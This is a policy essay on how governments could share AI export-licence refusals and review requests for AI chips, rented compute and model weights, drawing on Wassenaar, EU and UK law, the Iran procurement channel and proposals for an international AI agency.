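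Copying works quickly when the countries involved make most of the product. It works less well for finished AI chips, which are traded in many countries that don't make them. Since July 2025, Malaysia, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, has required a permit and 30 days' notice to export or transship American AI chips. This gives Malaysian officials information about planned shipments that they can share with BIS.

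The duty to report refusals under the Wassenaar Arrangement applies only to items on Wassenaar's own list. Two countries with identical controls on items outside that list don't have to tell each other whom they have refused, unless they agree to do so separately.

### What other governments can review

A partner government that receives a warning can refuse a sale only if its own law gives it authority over that sale. American law has gone furthest in covering rented compute, but that authority is disputed. The laws of the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and China mostly cover goods, software and technology. They apply to chips and sometimes to model weights, but are hard to apply to a customer who receives only computing time or a model's answers.

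EU governments issue export licences under a common regulation. According to EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2016)616* (2021), the common list implements the controls agreed in all four supplier regimes. Under the regulation, making listed software or technology available electronically to someone outside the EU counts as an export. Sending closed weights to Brazil could therefore need a licence if they were listed or if the catch-all control applied. Renting out a server in Frankfurt is harder to fit under this definition because the customer needn't receive any listed software.

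The EU also has the best existing rule on repeat applications. If a member state wants to approve a deal essentially identical to one that another member state has refused, it must first consult that state, which has ten working days to reply. It may still approve the deal, but it must then explain its decision to the other member states and the Commission.

British law started from the same text, the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009), which already covered software and technology sent electronically. The UK kept that regulation and has amended it since Brexit. The UK Government (2025) marks the entries on its control list that come from Wassenaar's two sensitive lists, so a licensing officer can see which refusals need a prompt notice. The EU's newer regulation applies in Northern Ireland, so exporters in Belfast and London can face different rules for the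 same item.

The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 could also cover transfers of model weights. It lets ministers review deals that give someone control over valuable information or software, including licences to use them. In July 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. A British developer's deal to hand over its weights looks similar, but an ordinary subscription to a hosted model does not, because the customer gets no control over the model.

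Japan's trade ministry licenses listed goods and technology under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which also covers technology passed to some people inside Japan. The ministry widened its catch-all control on conventional weapons in October 2025. It can therefore stop a chip sale or the transfer of a technical file because of a warning about the buyer. It's much less clear that the ministry could stop an Osaka data centre from renting out processor time, unless the operator also supplied controlled technology.

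China can restrict exports under its Export Control Law of 2020 and a separate catalogue of technologies. In August 2020 it added personalised recommendation technology to the catalogue, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's algorithm. It could add a closed model's weights in the same way. Chinese developers have published very capable weights for anyone to download, apparently without trouble from the licensing authorities. China doesn't seem to have published a rule requiring foreign users of its hosted models to get a licence. It belongs to only one of the four supplier regimes, the nuclear one, so it has no duty to act when a partner government refuses to export a computer.

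### What governments share about AI now

Most documented information sharing supports enforcement after a violation. In June 2023 the export-control agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) agreed to coordinate their enforcement and share information about violations. Their immediate concern was Russia, which was buying Western electronics through front companies in third countries. The same methods apply to AI chips, but the agencies haven't published how many AI cases they have exchanged.

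After Singapore police charged three men in February 2025 over servers that probably contained Nvidia chips, the law minister, K. Shanmugam, said Singapore had asked the United States and Malaysia where the servers had gone. Singaporean officers also joined BIS agents on the visit to Megaspeed a few months later. In both cases, the governments were looking for chips that had already been sold.

National AI institutes share information from testing models. The US and British institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024. A wider network, launched that November with ten members, has run joint tests to see whether institutes get the same results from the same model. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its work can help governments agree on which models are dangerous enough to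 need screening, but its published results don't identify which customers to refuse. Institutes may not be free to share all their test results, since developers give access on agreed terms, and Anthropic gave the British institute no access to Mythos 5.1.

Public warnings are even more general. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that the Five Eyes countries were warning that frontier AI could accelerate both cyberattacks and cyber defence. Such a warning could reasonably lead a licensing officer in Canberra to look harder at requests for these models, but it wouldn't help her recognise a front company.

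Pax Silica is the most ambitious of the new groups but the least developed as a way to share licence refusals. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. The first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined within about ten weeks. Its declaration commits members to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern, but it isn't binding and doesn't set up a system for denial notices. There is no public record of members exchanging refusals through it.

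Pax Silica's membership would make it a useful place to start. None of the four South-East Asian countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 belongs to any of the supplier regimes, but one, Singapore, signed the Pax Silica declaration. BIS evidently didn't consider that enough to leave Singapore off the list. A government that faces American penalties for tolerating evasion may want something in return for sharing its files, and early warning about bad buyers would be a decent offer.

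The US government doesn't always tell its partners much either. In April 2025, BIS imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20 chips for China by private letter, and the only public record was Nvidia's securities filing, according to The National Law Review. BIS may well have briefed close allies in confidence, but everyone else had to learn of the requirement from that filing.

### A denial notice for an AI request

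A notice is most useful when someone else could supply the same thing. Notices are therefore more useful for compute, since data centres all over the world run the same few kinds of chip, than for the best closed models. Stanford's AI Index, cited in the National Law Review, credits American organisations with 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones with 35, while no other country had more than eight. An applicant that can't get an American developer's weights will probably try a Chinese developer next, and China is unlikely to honour an American notice.

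The existing Wassenaar form for sensitive items is a good base, but its fields for number of units and delivery address don't fit a compute rental or a fine-tuning contract. The notice below adds what a reviewer of AI requests needs. The company and the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Applicant | Harrow Bay Computing, Kuala Lumpur, with its registration number |
| Parents and controllers | A holding company in Labuan; a 45% shareholder in Shenzhen; both directors by name |
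| Site | Street address and a 3-megawatt power connection |
| Kind of access | Purchase of chips (other choices: rental, hosted model, fine-tuning, weights) |
| Compute | 2,000 H100s, or about 31.7 million TPP |
| Stated use | Weather forecasts for insurers |
| Reason for refusal | Main customer not disclosed; suspected link to a military institute |
| Confidence | Moderate |
| What would change the decision | A customer contract that officials can verify |
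| Date and expiry | 1 March 2027; expires after three years, with a review after one |
| Contact and handling | A named officer; recipients may warn suppliers that a notice exists, but not why |

In April, Harrow Bay asks a Dutch distributor for the same 2,000 chips in 250 servers. H100 servers exceed Wassenaar's threshold for computers, so the distributor applies to the Dutch authorities for a licence. An official searches for the registration number and finds the refusal because of the notice. Without the notice, the official would see a plausible forecasting business with a lease and enough electricity for the chips, and might well approve the sale. Instead, the official calls the American contact and asks Harrow Bay for the customer contract. Harrow Bay sends a one-page letter from a client nobody can trace, and the Dutch government refuses too.

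Sending Nvidia chips from the Netherlands to Malaysia requires a US reexport licence, so a careful distributor would have applied to BIS anyway. The notice helps when the distributor is careless or dishonest. Notice from the Dutch to BIS helps even more, because if the Dutch refuse Harrow Bay first and it then orders from Texas, BIS has no other routine way to learn of the refusal.

Officials who receive the notice should make a phone call and ask harder questions rather than automatically refuse the applicant. If officials refused all 114 applicants flagged in the earlier example and every partner copied them, the 98 honest applicants would lose access to chips in a dozen countries because of one country's error. The drug company in São Paulo could be one of them and might never find out why it was refused. The government that issues a notice should normally tell the applicant about it,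 and withdraw it everywhere once the company has answered the concern.

### Where the notice fails

Harrow Bay's owners could register a new company. The no-undercut rules apply to the same recipient or end user, and a search on the old registration number would not find the new company. Directors and shareholders are harder to change, although an owner can pay a relative to sign instead. For a data centre, the best identifier may be the site, because a 3-megawatt power connection is expensive to move. If two unrelated companies request thousands of chips for the same address, reviewers should ask why. The site is much less useful for screening requests for a hosted model, because the customer needs only a laptop.

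The owners could also rent the chips. If Harrow Bay asks the data centre in Osaka for computing time, the operator may not need a Japanese licence, in which case no official would review the request or read the notice. This is why the table lets governments warn suppliers. Wassenaar's procedures treat exchanged information as privileged diplomatic communications, and that confidentiality extends to any use a member makes of it. Partners would need different terms for AI that at least allow them to tell an operator to call the ministry before signing a contract.

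Some refusals never lead to a notice to partner governments. An applicant that expects a refusal can withdraw before officials decide, and BIS returns many applications without action. Companies also turn customers away on their own. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but because this was a private decision, no government had to warn another. A notice system should therefore include applications withdrawn after officials raised a serious concern, and mark those concerns as unproven.

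Secret sources cause a harder problem. Suppose the evidence against Harrow Bay came from an intercepted phone call. BIS won't put that in a notice to twenty governments, so it writes "suspected link to a military institute", and a Dutch official who knows nothing more has to decide how much to trust it. The confidence field helps a little. Close intelligence partners can ask for more through their own channels, but Malaysia, where the chips would be, probably can't.

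Companies are also reluctant to have their applications shared because they contain trade secrets. An application may list a cloud company's customers, the price of its chips or the data it wants to use for fine-tuning, and a partner government may own shares in a competitor. Governments can leave most of this out of the notice, because a partner needs only the company's identity and a rough description of the request to recognise a second application. Governments could go further and compare scrambled company numbers, revealing a name only when two files match. Simple scrambling wouldn't be enough, because British company numbers have eight characters and a computer can try all 100 million all-digit combinations within seconds. Cryptographers have better methods that let two parties find their common entries without exposing the rest, but each government would have to trust and maintain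 the software.

The hardest failure to fix is that a partner may understand the notice and still allow the sale. At about $281,000 a server, the price in the California smuggling case, Harrow Bay's order would be worth about $70 million. The American seller has already lost the sale, and a Dutch or Japanese competitor could gain it. None of the four regimes forbids the sale. A partner can say that it consulted, found the evidence thin and reached its own conclusion, and that conclusion will sometimes be right.

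The EU's rule offers a reasonable compromise for AI requests. A government considering a request that a partner had refused would have to consult that partner before approving it, wait a fixed number of days for an answer, and give all the partners its reasons if it went ahead. The rule should also cover catch-all refusals, since many AI refusals will be of that kind. The government could still approve the sale, but its partners would know in time to watch where the chips went and reconsider sending their own.

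## How an international body could review requests

No international body approves AI transfers. The closest precedent is the procurement channel for Iran, through which seven governments and the UN Security Council reviewed sales of nuclear and dual-use goods from January 2016 until September 2025.

### The Iran procurement channel

Under the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal and required every state to get the Council's approval before supplying Iran with most goods on the nuclear suppliers' control lists. The requirement also covered related training, technical help and finance. An AI body would similarly need to review services as well as goods, because rented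 compute and help with fine-tuning can matter as much as a shipment.

Only governments could submit proposals. The JCPOA Joint Commission's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017) told exporters to apply to their own authorities and warned that the Security Council wouldn't answer companies. Each proposal named the exporter and importer, described the item and its use, and gave the address where Iran would use it. An Iranian authority had to certify the stated use. The notes to the application form in the Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016) advised against descriptions as general as "tools".

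A working group of the seven governments, including Iran's, then reviewed the proposal. The EU coordinated but had no vote. The JCPOA's *Annex IV* gave members 20 working days to approve or reject, and any of them could ask for 10 more. A member that had not responded after 30 days counted as consenting. One rejection blocked the proposal unless two members referred it to the full Joint Commission, which could approve it only by consensus. The objecting government also sat on the Commission, so a referral could succeed only if that government dropped its objection.

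The recommendation went back to the Security Council and took effect after five working days unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting it, according to the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2016). One government could stop a sale in the working group, but any permanent member of the Council could keep a sale from being rejected there by vetoing the resolution against it. After the United States left the deal in May 2018 and lost its say in the working group, it would have needed nine Council votes and no veto from Russia or China to stop a sale.

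The Council's facilitator, an ambassador whom the members chose each year, reported on the results. The *Eighteenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (Frazier, 2024) lists 52 proposals filed by five states by December 2024. The Council had approved 37 and refused 5, and states had withdrawn the other 10. Reviews took 50 calendar days on average, a little faster than BIS's average in 2025, but the channel handled only about six proposals a year. Exporters also needed a licence from their own government.

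Most of the proposals came early. *Eighth six-month report of the Facilitator* (Pecsteen de Buytswerve, 2019) records 44 by the end of 2019, which leaves only eight for the next five years. In the second half of 2020, the working group considered three new ones, all from one state (JCPOA Joint Commission, *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council*, 2020). By May 2025 the group had met 99 times, including five meetings in the previous six months with nothing to review (JCPOA Joint Commission, *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council*, 2025). American sanctions probably explain most of the decline, since a UN letter of approval is little use to a company that would lose its American bank for making the sale.

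After delivery, Iran had to give the IAEA access to the places where it used specialised nuclear imports. For dual-use goods, it had to let the exporting state carry out checks on terms the two governments agreed. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, thought these arrangements too weak. Its report *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* urged the United States to presume denial unless the buyer had no military ties and someone reliably checked the goods in Iran. The facilitators' totals don't show whether the Institute was right, because they count decisions and don't track what happened to the goods.

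Members also struggled to keep the control lists current. In November 2019 the facilitator proposed adopting the nuclear suppliers' latest versions, but one Council member put a hold on the change. Five years later Frazier was still citing the old dual-use list, so the update apparently never went through. Nuclear equipment changes slowly enough that this is tolerable, but a list of AI chips left unchanged for five years could easily omit the chips most buyers want.

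The channel ended with the deal. Resolution 2231 contained a "snapback", under which the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to continue the relief, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered it in August 2025, and a resolution to continue the relief failed in September with 4 votes for, 9 against and 2 abstentions, by the United Nations' count. Russia and China deny that the snapback took effect, and were still arguing about it with the other permanent members at a meeting in June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Russia argued there, according to a United Nations transcript, that the resolution's restrictions had expired on 18 October 2025, which would also have closed the channel.

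### Nuclear safeguards and sanctions exemptions

IAEA safeguards work differently, because the supplier's government decides on each sale and the agency has no vote. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, suppliers may sell nuclear material and specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons only if the material comes under IAEA inspection. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has generally also required the buyer to accept inspection of all its nuclear material, not just the purchase. An AI version would require a country to open its large data centres to inspectors before anyone shipped it chips.

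Inspectors can weigh nuclear material, seal containers and leave cameras running, but only while the host government cooperates. Iran stopped implementing the 2015 nuclear deal's extra monitoring in February 2021. It later removed the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras and barred several experienced inspectors, as its safeguards agreement allowed. The agency lost track of Iran's centrifuge production, but in October 2024 it could still estimate that Iran held 6,604.4 kilograms of enriched uranium, relying on Iranian figures for a small part of the total. According to *Sixteenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (Frazier, 2023), the agency would have had to establish a new baseline if Iran had resumed cooperation. Inspectors who lost access to a data centre could likewise recount the chips when they returned.

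UN sanctions committees, each made up of all 15 Security Council members, decide whether to grant individual exceptions to a ban. The North Korea committee, for example, considers requests from aid groups to bring in goods that the sanctions would otherwise block. These committees usually circulate a request with a deadline and approve it if no member objects by then. The Council used the same procedure for some requests involving Iran that fell outside the procurement channel. In August 2019, a Council member asked for permission to make a transfer covered by the missile restrictions, but three other members objected and the request failed.

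A UN sanctions committee has no inspectors of its own, so it reads what the applicant sends and relies on member states, or on a panel of experts if it has one, to find violations. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the North Korea panel, which closed the next month. The Iran committee, which the UN Secretariat treats as restored by the snapback, hasn't been able to operate regularly.

### Proposals for AI

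The main proposals from 2025 and 2026 focus on finding chips and verifying how their owners use them. The proposals' export restrictions are the closest they come to reviewing requests.

Two documents from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, propose international controls on AI chips and models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that members share a list of countries under export control for AI chips, "in effect requiring a license from an international authority". Chip owners would register each chip and its location with a central regulator, and every sale would require an update to the register. The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would also limit what a recipient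 could do with a model. It would ban further training of existing models above a set amount of compute, and allow large training runs to use only techniques that a technical body has approved.

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international AI agency and a Secure Chips Agreement. Chip makers and resellers would first report transfers to a registry, with random audits and built-in security features added later. Members would restrict other countries' access to the most advanced chips. Membership would be the main test, so an honest company could lose access because its government chose not to join.

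Any of these bodies would need sales records from every member, a right to enter data centres, and members willing to refuse exports when it told them to. Some of the plans also depend on chips that can meter their own use or prove what training they ran. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no such mechanism yet meets the standard needed for governance. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines whether chip tracking and on-site inspection are technically feasible for such agreements, but sets aside the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that would probably decide whether governments signed.

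### One request from start to finish

Suppose Volta Language Systems, an invented company in Ghana, wants 5,000 H100s and the weights of a closed American model to build health and tax services in West African languages. Ghana belongs to none of the four supplier regimes. The chips would draw about 6.5 megawatts and could perform 10^26 training operations in about 19 months at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier.

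The first choice is who files. If it had to be the exporter's government, as in the Iran channel, Washington could end the matter by doing nothing. So Ghana's government should be able to file. It should also file twice, once for the chips and once for the weights, because the Iran channel decided each proposal as a whole and a doubt about one item could sink the rest. With 20 member governments, the rules might be:

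| | 5,000 chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Objections needed to refuse | Three | One, with reasons |
| A member that doesn't answer | Counts as consent | Counts as refusal |
| Delivery | Four batches of 1,250 | Only after a year of hosted use |
| Successful appeal | Takes effect unless members unanimously reject it | Sends the case back for a new vote |

If each of the 20 governments independently objected to 5% of harmless requests, a rule that let one objection block a request would approve only 36% of them. Requiring three objections would raise that to 92%. The gap would be smaller in practice because governments object in blocs. Requiring three could also let a dangerous request through, because only one government may know that the buyer is a front company. For chips, the body could instead let a single objection delay delivery by a month while inspectors visit the site and ask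 who the customers are. It can be lenient about chips because it can stop later batches, but it should refuse requests for model weights by default because it can't take weights back.

If one member objected because of secret intelligence about a Volta shareholder, it could show the evidence to three security-cleared reviewers from countries with nothing to gain from the sale. The reviewers would tell the other members only whether the evidence supported the objection. Volta would learn which shareholder was the problem and could buy that person out. The Iran channel had no such reviewers. Objectors were supposed to give relevant information but could withhold what was confidential. The JCPOA Joint Commission's *Statement on Confidentiality in the Procurement Working Group and the Joint Commission* made each government responsible for protecting the files it received.

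The American developer also has secrets to protect. The body would want to know how much the model could help with weapons, but detailed test results would be useful to any member that wanted such help. Testers could work on the developer's servers and give the body only the scores, not the transcripts. The body should never hold a copy of the model's weights, because that would give thieves a second place to steal them from.

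If the Iran channel refused a proposal, the exporting state could correct it and file again, but the company could not appeal. By contrast, people on the UN's al-Qaida sanctions list can ask an independent ombudsperson to review their case. A recommendation to remove the person takes effect after 60 days unless the committee unanimously disagrees or the Security Council takes the case over. The appeal rule for chips in the table copies this procedure. If the same rule applied to model weights, one mistaken decision by an appeal panel could release a file permanently.

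Volta would probably get its chips in batches, and the developer would probably run the model for it at a site in Accra. Inspectors could then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips. If 250 of the 5,000 chips had gone missing, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Sampling doesn't work for the model's weights, because inspectors can't rule out a hidden copy.

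### Who would accept its decisions

An international body with published criteria would appeal to Ghana because the body would have to consider Volta's application on its merits. G42 got its chips after the Emirati government had promised to invest in the United States, and few countries can afford to do the same. The Iran channel's record is encouraging. It approved 37 of the 42 proposals it decided, even though most of the reviewers deeply distrusted Iran.

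A refusal would also be easier to accept if it came from 20 governments, several of which sold no chips. When the United States refuses alone, the applicant can reasonably suspect it of protecting American companies. But countries that the body refused might see it as a cartel of suppliers, especially if chips were restricted for every country outside the agreement, as Belfield proposes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered its members help with civilian nuclear power in exchange for inspections. An AI treaty would need to offer something similar, perhaps guaranteed hosted access or a share of computing time, and to give buyers as well as sellers seats on the body. Iran, for example, sat on the working group that reviewed its own imports. But if the body included many buyers, its members might start trading votes.

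Supporters also hope that a common body would leave refused buyers with no other supplier. Resolution 2231 came close to this on paper because it bound every UN member. A treaty binds only the countries that join, and an AI treaty without China would leave a large gap. The gap may be manageable for chips for now, since Huawei can't make enough for Chinese developers. The hope is weak for model weights even if China joins, because Volta can download Qwen without filing a request.

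Vetoes are a serious objection to an international body, and majority voting would only partly answer it, because the United States and China are unlikely to let other governments outvote them on technology they consider vital to their security. They might accept majority rule for chips if they kept a veto over their own companies' model weights. Requiring governments to explain each veto would at least embarrass one that used it to help an exporter. Adding reviewers also makes leaks more likely, though choosing people with security clearances would reduce that risk. It would not remove it, because every member would still learn who had requested what.

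Slow review is less of a problem for any single request than for the number of requests a body can handle. The Iran working group held nearly two meetings for every proposal it received. At that pace, an international body could handle a few dozen requests a year, so it would have to leave small orders to national officials and review only requests for thousands of chips or for a frontier model's weights.

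*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concedes that such agreements are hard to protect against a country that later decides to break them. If Ghana expelled the inspectors after the second batch, the body could withhold the other 2,500 chips, but the first 2,500 would keep running. A supplier can also withdraw. The Iran channel stayed open under the same rules for seven years after the United States left, but it had very little to review. An approval for Volta would likewise have little effect if Washington declined to license the chips.
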